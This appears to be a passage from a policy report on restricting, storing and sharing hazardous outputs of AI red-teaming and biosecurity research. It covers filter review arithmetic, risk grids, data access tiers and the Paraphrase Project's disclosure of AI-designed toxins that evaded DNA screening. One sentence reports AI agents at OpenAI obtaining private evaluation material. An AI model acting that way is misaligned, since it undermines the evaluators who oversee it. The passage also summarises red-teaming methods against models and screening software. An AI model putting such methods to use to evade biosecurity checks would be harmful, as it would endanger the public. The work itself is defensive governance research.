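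The line is a problem because one person can design a virus and another can build it. The policy covers a scientist who applies to NIH for money to make a dangerous virus she designed, but not a thief who copies the file from her university's server and builds the virus without NIH funding.

Designs are also becoming less like guesses. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center said at the workshop that a design tool can be useful without being completely accurate. Stuart agreed, and said that being able to filter designs matters more than being able to produce them, because a good filter saves a lot of laboratory work. This weakens her other argument. A file of 10,000 random proposals is little use to an attacker, but the ten that survive a good filter could be worth stealing, even though both files are equally "computational".

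On balance, the line is sensible for deciding what the government should pay for. A ban on designing dangerous things would be hard to enforce and would restrict a lot of useful research. But the line doesn't justify letting a laboratory keep its most dangerous designs on an ordinary shared drive. The government could have left the design work legal and still set conditions for storing the results. It could have extended the "stringent cybersecurity practices" that the policy already calls for in the safety plans of risky laboratory projects.

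Most public criticism has instead been that the policy goes too far. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the broad categories will stop research the country needs for future outbreaks. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. These critics were discussing laboratory experiments, but if they are right, the government would do at least as much harm by extending vague definitions to computer files, which are far more numerous.

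### What scientists said at the 2025 workshop

The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports on a workshop that focused on sharing computational results. The workshop produced no joint recommendations, and the views in the report are those of individual speakers. Most of them wanted openness to remain the norm, but they differed on how much a restriction could achieve when an exception was made.

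Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke for a website that posts about 20,000 scientific papers a month before peer review, was the most doubtful about restrictions. He thought they were sometimes necessary but usually futile, because they only delay the spread of information. He also warned that removing a paper can draw attention to it, so it is sometimes safer to leave a risky one up. That is a good reason to check papers before they are posted. His warning applies less to a red-teaming log that has never left a company's server, since nobody outside would notice if the company restricted access to it. A delay can also be useful if defenders use the time.

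Stuart doubted that withholding data from a published model would stop a determined attacker, who could retrain it on other data, and he thought it would leave honest users with a worse tool. Nick Sofroniew explained that EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, had removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM-3 model. The model stayed useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks involving viruses, which matters to vaccine developers.

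The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) reports that several speakers preferred to control who gets access. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, wanted low-risk tools to stay open and riskier ones to carry stricter conditions. She added that this would cost a lot of money, which university researchers and small companies do not have. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison accepted controlled access for very specific needs, but thought scientists should consider earlier whether to do the most dangerous research at all.

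In her talk, Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory recommended nuclear regulation as a model, meaning its trade controls, testing bans, monitoring and international cooperation rather than the born-secret rule. These measures mostly deal with materials and equipment that an inspector can find, whereas a computer file is much easier to hide.

The *Science* editor Valda Vinson said that journals consult several experts on borderline papers but "don't really have a good general solution". Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was happier with this approach. He described how an editor at *Science* took advice, including from law enforcement, and limited what a paper on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild populations) disclosed. An editor at *Nature* considered a paper on making opiates in yeast just as carefully and decided not to limit it. Oye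 thought this worked well as long as the editors and authors were trustworthy. He also recognized that if nobody shares dangerous knowledge, editors and safety officers will not know enough to judge the next paper.

Before Diggans and his colleagues at Microsoft published their screening results, they sent the report to many reviewers, who disagreed largely because some would tolerate more risk than others. The most cautious had the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Sofroniew's reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because his company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. That suggests the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of experts. But the easier agreement wasn't necessarily better, since a narrow question can leave out a danger that a more cautious reviewer would have raised.

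Testing the designs would settle some of these arguments, but Diggans said that nobody can responsibly make the proteins to find out whether they would be good weapons. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested doing the risky experiments in government facilities under strict controls. The botulinum case shows why this could be useful, but the facility would need to protect its results as carefully as its samples.

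Participants also worried about results that are harmless separately but dangerous together. One gave the example of a published study that explains how to get from A to B and a new one that explains how to get from B to C. An editor who doesn't know about the first study may have no reason to object to the second, even though together they explain how to get from A to C.

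## Restricting every output first or grading outputs one by one

Biologists have mostly argued about papers that someone had already singled out, but an automated red-teaming run can produce 100,000 outputs overnight before anyone has read one. The organization running it therefore needs a default. It can restrict the whole run and release outputs found to be harmless, or leave the run open and restrict outputs found to be dangerous. Where a single output could contribute to mass harm, the better default is probably to restrict everything for a few weeks and then require someone to justify any restriction that continues. For parcel lockers and most other subjects, grading outputs one by one is enough.

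### Reasons to restrict first

A company that withholds a file can still release it later, but it can't recall a file once it is public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about dangerous biological data on the open web. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Axios that people keep being surprised by what AI can do, and that the worst outcomes are worth preventing even if nobody knows when they might happen. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article.

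The argument supports a short restriction much better than a long one, because delay also does irreversible damage. If an engineer who finds a flaw has to wait three months to tell the person who could fix it, customers are exposed in the meantime. The argument is also about public release, so it gives little reason to hide a log from a colleague.

Speed is another reason to restrict every output first. A model writes faster than people can read, so if outputs stay open until a person reviews them, there is always an exposed backlog, and every new run adds to it. The usual reply is that software can do the first sorting within minutes, but how well that works depends on the mistakes the software makes.

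The person who made an output is also often a poor judge of it. Atanda and colleagues' RAND framework is for biosecurity researchers, but they concede that some of its questions may be beyond the research team's expertise, and they accept "I don't know" as an answer. A software engineer whose chatbot has produced something about toxins would know much less.

Restricting the file doesn't make the engineer better informed, though, and someone still has to judge the file eventually. At the 2025 workshop that the National Academies reported on, one participant argued that people working where AI meets biology should assess risks by default rather than assume that nobody can anticipate them. That is reasonable, but the assessment is more useful if the file hasn't already spread.

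### Reasons not to

Most of what a run produces is false, already public or trivial. Restricting it seems wasteful, although little is lost if nobody would have opened the file. Public material is not always harmless. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical publications. The program never led to the planned attack, so the case also shows that much work remains between reading journals and carrying out an attack.

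The main harm from restricting every output first is that defenders may not be able to get files they need. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours asked more than a dozen biosecurity experts about information hazards and published eleven of the replies as *Anonymous answers*. One expert said that companies that check DNA orders have to decide whether a sequence is dangerous, but the government tells them about only some of the sequences it worries about. As a result, the companies are "treated as if they're untrusted third parties", even though they are supposed to stop attackers.

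Restricting every output can also make the dangerous files harder to tell from the harmless ones. If all 100,000 outputs have the same red label, staff soon learn that most labelled files are harmless, and they may handle the hundred dangerous ones as casually as the rest. Supporters of early restriction can answer that reviewers will grade the files inside the locked store. This is a good answer, but those who give it accept that grading is necessary and disagree only about when to do it.

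Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Another of the experts said that a few people in biosecurity had gained great influence by controlling sensitive information, and that others can't correct errors in threat models they aren't allowed to see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI testing. Full transcripts help outside evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results, but they may contain hazardous information. The paper suggests redaction, non-disclosure agreements and sending the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

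The experts were divided. One wanted to disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, recalling that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it. That complaint deserves some weight because automated red-teaming does something similar on a much larger scale.

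The most worrying objection to restricting every output first is that it deters testing. If every test creates material that a company must guard, with penalties for mistakes, a small company can avoid the trouble by not testing, which leaves its model just as dangerous without anyone knowing. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because tests that are never run leave no record. The best precaution is to keep the early duties light, perhaps a locked folder and a short list of people who may open it, and to apply them only to a few named subjects.

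### What a good filter can and can't do

Suppose a run produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. A reviewer takes 15 minutes to check each output. These numbers are invented, but the catch rate is close to the 94.8% that Anthropic's nuclear classifier achieved in its test.

The filter catches 95 hazardous outputs and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,998, which brings the total flagged to 2,093.

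| Group | Outputs | Hazardous | Hours to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run | 100,000 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Flagged | 2,093 | 95 | 523 |
| Not flagged | 97,907 | 5 | 24,477 |

One person would need more than 12 years to review the whole run but only about 13 weeks to review the flagged outputs. Still, only one flagged output in 22 is hazardous, because harmless outputs are far more common and the filter flags some of them.

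If the company grades outputs one by one and restricts whatever the filter flags, the 95 are exposed only until the filter has run. If a person has to confirm each flag first, some stay exposed for up to 13 weeks. The five that the filter missed stay exposed in either case, and nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

Restricting everything at creation covers all 100 hazardous outputs from the start. But if the company then releases whatever the filter did not flag, it releases the same five hazardous outputs, only a few minutes later. To keep those five restricted, it must also restrict 97,902 harmless outputs or spend 24,477 hours reviewing the unflagged ones. Spot checks would hardly help, because a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged outputs at random would spend 250 hours and have a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

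A more sensitive filter might catch 99 of the 100 hazardous outputs but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewing all 10,089 flagged outputs would take the company about 2,522 hours. Each of the four extra catches would require about 500 more hours of review, which might be worthwhile for scenarios about pathogens but not for ones about parcel lockers.

The example also overestimates the reviewers' accuracy and speed. If they wrongly cleared one in ten of the hazardous outputs they saw, nine or ten more would be released, about twice as many as the filter missed. The example allows fifteen minutes per output, but the specialists who graded dangerous answers for *SciHazard* took nearly an hour and a half over each one. At that pace, reviewing the flagged outputs alone would take about 3,080 hours.

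The five missed outputs are also unlikely to be a random selection, because a filter tends to miss what its designers did not think of, and that may include the newest ideas. In the most dangerous subjects, this is a good reason to keep the unflagged outputs restricted and review each one only when somebody asks for it. If defenders asked for 200, the reviews would take 50 hours, and nobody would have to read the rest.

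### A restriction with a deadline

Presumptive restriction with a review deadline differs from the other two rules because the burden of proof shifts at the deadline from those who want an output released to those who want to keep it restricted.

The nuclear presumption works roughly like this inside the US government, and ordinary classification has a similar rule. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), contractors or grantees without classification authority who produce something that seems to need classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This rule depends on the author noticing that the material may need classifying, whereas a rule for red-teaming would have to cover outputs that nobody has read.

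The government has reversed its rules for cases of doubt. President Reagan's order of April 1982 was number 12356, although an online copy is titled *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982). It required officials with a reasonable doubt about whether to classify something to protect it as classified until an authorized official decided, within 30 days. If they doubted the level, they had to use the higher one in the meantime. Under Obama's order, officials may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, and they must choose the lower level if they are unsure between two.

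None of these provisions covers what happens if the official misses the deadline. If the restriction continues, a slow reviewer can impose a permanent ban without giving a reason. If it lapses, anyone who wants dangerous outputs released only has to generate more than the reviewers can read. In the invented example, three full-time reviewers could barely finish the flagged outputs in 30 days. A company that did such a run every week would need about 13 reviewers.

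A sensible compromise would let the restriction on unflagged outputs lapse automatically in most subjects, but keep flagged outputs restricted until a named person had decided on them. If that person missed the deadline, the case would go to their superior. When a restriction lapsed, the output would become an ordinary company file, and the company could still choose not to publish it.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out what a decision to restrict research material should contain. The reviewers would have to write down:

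1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction or controlled access would be enough;
4. the level of disclosure they have chosen;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

A missing item would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record that the restriction exists and when it is due for reconsideration, without revealing the content. Outsiders could then challenge a restriction that stayed in place past that date. Navaie designed this for safety research and wants a committee for each decision, which would be far too slow for thousands of outputs. But reviewers could handle similar outputs together, and the last item is worth having even for a single file.

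### RAND's five-by-five grid

Atanda and colleagues' framework grades whole projects. Its first form takes under half an hour. If the project leader expects no information hazards and the managers agree, there is little more to fill in. Otherwise, the leader describes the worrying information, who might exploit it, how much harm they could do, and what would be lost by restricting it. The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Repeating both forms at the end of the project can catch hazards that nobody expected. This would be especially useful for AI, since nobody can list a model's outputs in advance.

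Four answers on the second form each receive a likelihood score from 1 to 5, and another four each receive a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts each average to what the framework calls an "anchored" score, and looks up the pair on a five-by-five grid.

The likelihood scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the rules that US intelligence analysts follow when they put probabilities into words. Analysts use seven ranges, and RAND merges the two lowest and the two highest to make five. A score of 1 covers probabilities up to 20%, 2 covers 20–45%, 3 covers 45–55%, 4 covers 55–80%, and 5 covers anything above 80%.

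The engineer with the parcel lockers can serve as an example, although RAND wrote the framework for biosecurity. One of her chatbot's replies describes a way to open a locker without its code. Suppose she gives it likelihood scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3, and consequence scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. Atanda and colleagues use the same pair of final scores in an example of their own, and it falls in the intermediate group:

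| Risk group | What the organization should do |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without the hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The company could therefore announce that it had found and fixed a weakness without including the reply, which seems right. But the last row would not help her, because the reply already exists. That row can help only someone who assesses the run beforehand and correctly guesses what it will produce.

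The grid works much less well for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose two other outputs could each lead to 10,000 deaths, with a probability of 0.01% for one and 1% for the other. The expected number of deaths is 1 for the first and 100 for the second, yet both outputs get a likelihood score of 1 and a consequence score of 5. Atanda and colleagues warn that this corner of the grid can put threats of little concern in the intermediate group, and they recommend calculating the expected harm directly. The grid is therefore weakest for the outputs that matter most, since most threat scenarios about mass harm belong in that corner.

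The framework is also slow to apply. Filling in both forms once for each of the 2,093 flagged outputs would take about 3,140 hours. The framework is better suited to deciding how strictly to handle a whole run than to sorting its individual outputs.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) would apply to new data, since most existing data can no longer be withdrawn.

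| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition of access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect people, animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
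| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would generally work inside a trusted research environment, a secure system that lets them analyse data without taking it away.

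There is some evidence that the data matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the viruses covered by BDL-1 out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained it further on human viruses, and its predictions improved. This supports restricting the data, but it also shows that leaving data out achieves little if anyone can download the model and train it on what was missing.

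Bloomfield and colleagues recognize that the levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and if that becomes common, the levels will need revising.

Researchers would assign their data a level before collecting it, and a committee would check the level. The restriction would begin at creation, as it does for nuclear secrets, but only for a few narrow kinds of data that experts chose in advance. Bloomfield and colleagues want those definitions to be objective because existing rules ask scientists to guess what they can "reasonably" anticipate. They also want a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. They point to NIH's committees on access to human genetic data, which can take months to answer a request and have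 made decisions that some scientists found arbitrary.

The levels would cover some AI output. A computer's prediction of a viral protein's structure, for example, counts as BDL-1, just like one measured in a laboratory. But a threat scenario in ordinary prose is not on the list of data types, so it would fall into BDL-0 and stay open however dangerous it was. The levels are for data that might train a model, so a red team would need another scale for what a person could do with an output.

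### The COVID-19 objection

A blog post by a University of Virginia author, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the levels but considers how they would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome alone would probably have been BDL-1, so the delay in sharing it might have been short, but much of the work on how the virus enters cells and escapes antibodies could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4.

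Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated this, and say that policymakers should remove restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a version for the journal *Science*, suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. But according to the blog post, a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and possibly before the panel had ever met.

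The objection is a good one, but it is mostly about who has to act first. The exception could begin automatically when a health authority reported a new outbreak, and the panel could then decide whether to end the exception. This would allow some unnecessary and irreversible releases, which is probably acceptable when a virus is already spreading, because the people fighting it need the data immediately. A red-teaming rule needs a similar exception for when attackers are already using a restricted method.

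### How grading adds to the danger

A thief who copied the invented run before anyone had sorted it would get one hazardous output for every thousand files. The flagged folder would have one in 22, and if the reviewers made no mistakes, their final folder would contain 95 hazardous outputs and nothing else. At 15 minutes a file, a thief with the reviewers' expertise would need about 250 hours on average to find the first hazardous output in the unsorted run, and between five and six hours in the flagged folder. Most thieves don't have that expertise and could not sort the files themselves, so an expert's marks showing which outputs would work may be more useful to them than the outputs.

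Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, a collection of viral sequences is BDL-1, but adding notes on what each sequence does can raise it to BDL-3 or BDL-4. The scores in a red-teaming log are notes of the same kind, and someone could use them to train a better attacker.

If a company restricts only the outputs that fail its review, anyone who sees a file disappear from a shared drive learns that an expert took it seriously, even if nothing is stolen. The no-comment rule for nuclear secrets exists for a similar reason. Restricting a whole run at creation has the advantage of revealing nothing about any particular file. But that advantage shrinks as the company releases the harmless files, because whatever stays restricted must be the dangerous part. The company could keep all 2,093 flagged outputs restricted to hide which 95 are dangerous, but then defenders couldn't use the 1,998 harmless ones.

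Reviewers can reduce the danger by writing less. A thief learns much less from "Restricted until March" than from a note explaining that a design would work with one step changed. Reviewers should be especially reluctant to correct a design that fails, since the correction may be all an attacker needs. But writing less is hard to combine with accountability. Navaie wants reviewers to explain in writing who could misuse the material and how, and anyone appealing a restriction would want to see that explanation. A good explanation, however, could be as dangerous as the output it describes.

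## Storing outputs and sharing them under controlled access

A company that restricts a dangerous file still has to store it and decide who may use it. This is fairly easy while nobody outside the company needs the file. It gets harder when the people who could fix the weakness described in the file work elsewhere, because each copy they receive could also leak.

The best-documented attempt to solve this problem is the Paraphrase Project. Researchers led by Microsoft found a way past the software that screens orders for DNA, kept quiet while the software's makers fixed the flaw, and then gave their most sensitive data to an outside body that holds restricted material and decides who may see it.

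### A flaw in DNA screening

Major DNA suppliers make genes to order and use software to check each order for sequences that resemble known toxins or dangerous viruses. In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether free AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that this software no longer recognized it. The redesigned protein would keep the original's shape and possibly its effect.

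Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin entirely on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run these through their screening software, which failed to catch them. Horvitz's web page *The Paraphrase Project* dates the first technical report to October 27, 2023. He and Wittmann shared it with a few trusted contacts, some in government. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official called the finding the field's first "zero day", a term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and have had no time to fix.

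Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's security staff and copied the way computer emergency response teams handle such flaws. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, people from several organizations worked discreetly for ten months on a fix. They expanded the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins that are commonly subject to export controls or raise similar concerns, and 10 came from viruses. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), an NPR story, reports more than 75,000 redesigned versions.

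Nobody made any of these proteins. The team used software to predict each one's structure, then scored how believable the prediction was and how closely it matched the original protein's structure. The versions that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for the screening software to catch.

The original software varied a lot, and one tool missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins. In December 2024, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the average detection rate for the likelier versions was 97% after the software makers patched their tools. This is a big improvement, but one tool could still perform poorly despite the high average, and an attacker needs only one supplier whose software fails. In July 2024, the team had told the International Gene Synthesis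 Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. Suppliers outside the group may have heard later or not at all.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that without laboratory work, it was unclear whether the redesigned proteins would behave like the originals, and that treaties against biological weapons might rule out such work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing the method on harmless proteins (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). According to Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026), the results suggest that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched software.

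The 2026 paper also tested the patched tools against another way of disguising an order. Two of the four tools remained effective without changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Wittmann and colleagues still expect screening by resemblance to fail eventually, as design tools become able to make working proteins that look less and less like natural ones.

### Deciding whom to tell

Jake Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since they were already close enough to the problem.

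The rule is an informal test of uplift, since someone with the skill to find a flaw would gain little from the details. But that person may never have thought to look for the flaw, and would then gain a lot from hearing that it exists. The rule therefore works best among people whose motives are not in doubt.

The team found it much harder to decide what to tell everyone else. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice from people who felt strongly on both sides. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said on the podcast that some people thought nobody should ever share such information, because misuse could be catastrophic. Others told the team that nobody could build defences without it.

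The December 2024 preprint left out many details, and when the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The request was fair, because reviewers can't judge a result they can't check. Alexanian had also heard from scientists who found the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data. The team responded by proposing a permanent gatekeeper for the most sensitive material, which let them restore much of the rest. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025.

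Wittmann says the major screening platforms patched the first flaw within a week or two, and the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. The team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Some of that time went into inventing a procedure that other teams can now copy, but a red team that tests a new model every few months could not wait nearly as long.

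### How the access scheme works

The gatekeeper is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organization in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* and the podcast together describe the procedure:

1. The authors sort the restricted data and code into tiers by how much they could help an attacker.
2. A researcher who wants some of it tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do.
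3. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
4. If the committee refuses, IBBIS gives the applicant its reasons and invites a reply.
5. If it approves, the applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and receives the files.

The authors sorted the material by asking what each item would let a malicious person do that free tools did not already allow. They included items that gave no such advantage in the published paper. Alexanian described three tiers for the rest. The last column of the table is an inference about how the patches affect each tier, and is not part of the scheme.

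| Tier | How it could help an attacker | What the patches probably change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesigned sequences | Saves the work of setting up the design tools | Makes most of the likelier ones recognizable to suppliers that have updated |
| Sequences with screening results | Shows which ones got through | Makes old results less useful, but not any record of what the patched software missed |
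| Complete code | Produces new versions on demand | Very little, since the code can keep producing new versions |

The second tier is more dangerous than the first only because of the grades attached to the sequences.

The committee assumes that most applicants should get access. Alexanian said the team borrowed from the way DNA suppliers check their customers and asked "what gets you out" rather than what gets you in. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either an affiliation with a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one.

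This seems right for data whose main users are people building better screening software. James Diggans told NPR that Twist Bioscience has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse biotechnology "may be very close to zero". His figure is encouraging, but it excludes anyone who fooled the screening, which is the group the project was worried about.

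Giving reasons for a refusal makes arbitrary decisions easier to challenge. It could also teach a dishonest applicant what to change next time, though IBBIS could reduce this risk by checking a second application more closely. A more serious weakness of the agreement is that IBBIS depends on an approved user's honesty and computer security once that person has the files. If the user broke the agreement, IBBIS could not recover the files.

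### Keeping the scheme alive

A custodian can run out of money or close while the files it holds are still dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity. The endowment is modelled on a Stanford University study of AI that is meant to last as long as the university. If IBBIS can't continue, other trusted organizations are to take over. This is unusually careful planning for a single paper's data set.

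The scheme also allows for declassification "when risks subside", a point that could differ by tier. Old screening results might become harmless once nearly every supplier had updated its software, whereas the code might stay dangerous for as long as suppliers' screening relies on resemblance. Setting a review date for each tier would help, because a custodian with a permanent endowment has little financial reason to complete declassification.

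IBBIS helped to produce the data it now guards, since its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the study. One advantage is that IBBIS understands the material. But someone who wanted the data to show that the study was wrong might prefer a committee with no connection to it.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have asked for the data, how many the committee has refused, or how long it takes to decide. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. IBBIS could publish these figures every year without revealing anything about the proteins.

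Some evidence suggests that this model of controlled access is spreading. Wittmann and colleagues also deposited the supplementary data from their 2026 paper with IBBIS. By October 2025, Alexanian was discussing a similar process with other groups that had hazardous data. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and AI tools in its new pandemic-preparedness system, with stricter checks on users who want the riskier ones.

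Other access controls are much less strict. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, two nonprofit organizations, hold a collection of biology papers that researchers use to test whether they can make an AI model forget dangerous knowledge. In their request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, they ask applicants for names, affiliations and collaborators, and for a promise not to pass the collection on without permission. They tell applicants to send an email if they have heard nothing after 24 hours. These checks are probably adequate for a collection of papers, since an attacker would mainly learn which papers were selected, but they would be too weak for a set of tested designs.

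All these schemes rest on the idea that the same material can be harmless or dangerous depending on who has it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) applies this idea to AI models, proposing that only verified users should be able to get dual-use answers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes a similar proposal for biological design tools, and points out that managed access also lets the provider oversee what people do with a tool. A custodian that sends out copies of a file cannot oversee what recipients do with them.

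### Bringing the code to the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want trusted research environments for the most dangerous pathogen data. In these environments, approved users send their programs to run on the secure computer that holds the data, and only results that somebody has checked may leave. Health researchers already work this way with patients' records on systems such as OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

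Such systems usually follow a checklist called the Five Safes:

- **People:** has the custodian verified who the users are?
- **Projects:** is the purpose acceptable?
- **Data:** does the environment hold only what the project needs?
- **Settings:** is the computer cut off from the internet and from unapproved software?
- **Outputs:** has someone independent checked the results before they leave?

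Suppose a start-up has written a new screening program and wants to know how many of the Paraphrase designs it catches. Under the present scheme, the start-up would apply to IBBIS and receive the sequences. In a trusted research environment, it would send in its program and might get back only the percentage caught, say 91%. The start-up would never hold the sequences, so nobody could steal them from its computers.

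The start-up would then want to see the 9% that its program had missed, because it can't easily fix mistakes it can't examine. Those are also the sequences the custodian would least like to release. The custodian could let the start-up's engineers study the failures on a screen inside the environment and take only the improved program away. This would work better for proteins than for written attack plans, because few people could memorize an average protein, which is a string of about 300 units, but a reader can remember the main idea of a plan.

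The checks on outputs matter because a dishonest user could write a program that hides the data in its results. A model trained inside the environment poses the same problem on a larger scale, since it may have absorbed its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users from taking out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. They also recognize that existing environments have served many users in health research but have not been shown to handle large AI training runs, which may need special computers.

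Trusted research environments cost money, and the engineer with the parcel lockers does not need one. Some other measures that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss would suit her better. She could log who opens each file, limit how much anyone can download at once, and watch for odd behaviour, such as a colleague copying everything a week before leaving. She could also plant a decoy, a fake file that nobody has an honest reason to open, and treat any attempt to open it as a warning. Decoys need care, because an honest colleague might mistake one for a real finding and waste a week on it.

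In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI obtained private evaluation material. This is a good reason to secure archives of such material against the models under test as well as human thieves.

### Raw outputs on request

Most red-teaming papers have no custodian for their outputs, and the researchers decide what to print and keep the rest. Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that some papers printed their full prompts, some deliberately withheld them, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

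Some of the answers they collected for their own paper contained usable harmful detail, so they print shortened examples that stop before the operative steps and offer the raw collection on request to researchers and to the safety teams of the affected developers. They also promise that, before releasing anything, they will notify the developers of the five open models they attacked. They reason that the paper gives an attacker little beyond its general finding about wording, because the attack method and the original instructions were already public.

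This is sensible, and much cheaper than an endowment. But it doesn't specify who counts as a researcher, who decides, or what recipients must promise. Feffer did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since moved to Cornell Tech. Ordinary career moves like this can make it unclear who is responsible for an old data set. A paragraph naming a custodian and a successor would settle that and take little effort to write.

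The paper also seems inconsistent about where the collection is. Its reproducibility statement lists the raw attacks and answers, with their labels, among the supplementary material, but its ethics statement says the authors do not release them publicly. Both can be true if the supplement goes only to reviewers and approved applicants, and the reproducibility statement does refer readers to the ethics statement for the conditions. But a supplement is easy to post in full by mistake, so it is safer to keep hazardous files out of it.

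Withholding outputs makes a result harder to check. Feffer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for instructions that can't be printed, which is to describe them on the paper's thirteen dimensions, such as length, subject and whether they include examples. Readers could then at least tell whether two exercises were comparable. A similar approach would work for outputs, with authors reporting how many there were, how they were graded and how often the graders disagreed.

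Offering outputs to the affected developers assumes that they will respond. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply, and left those models out. The companies may have had good reasons not to reply, but a researcher with an urgent warning would need a contact address that someone monitors.

### Dangers that a patch can and can't remove

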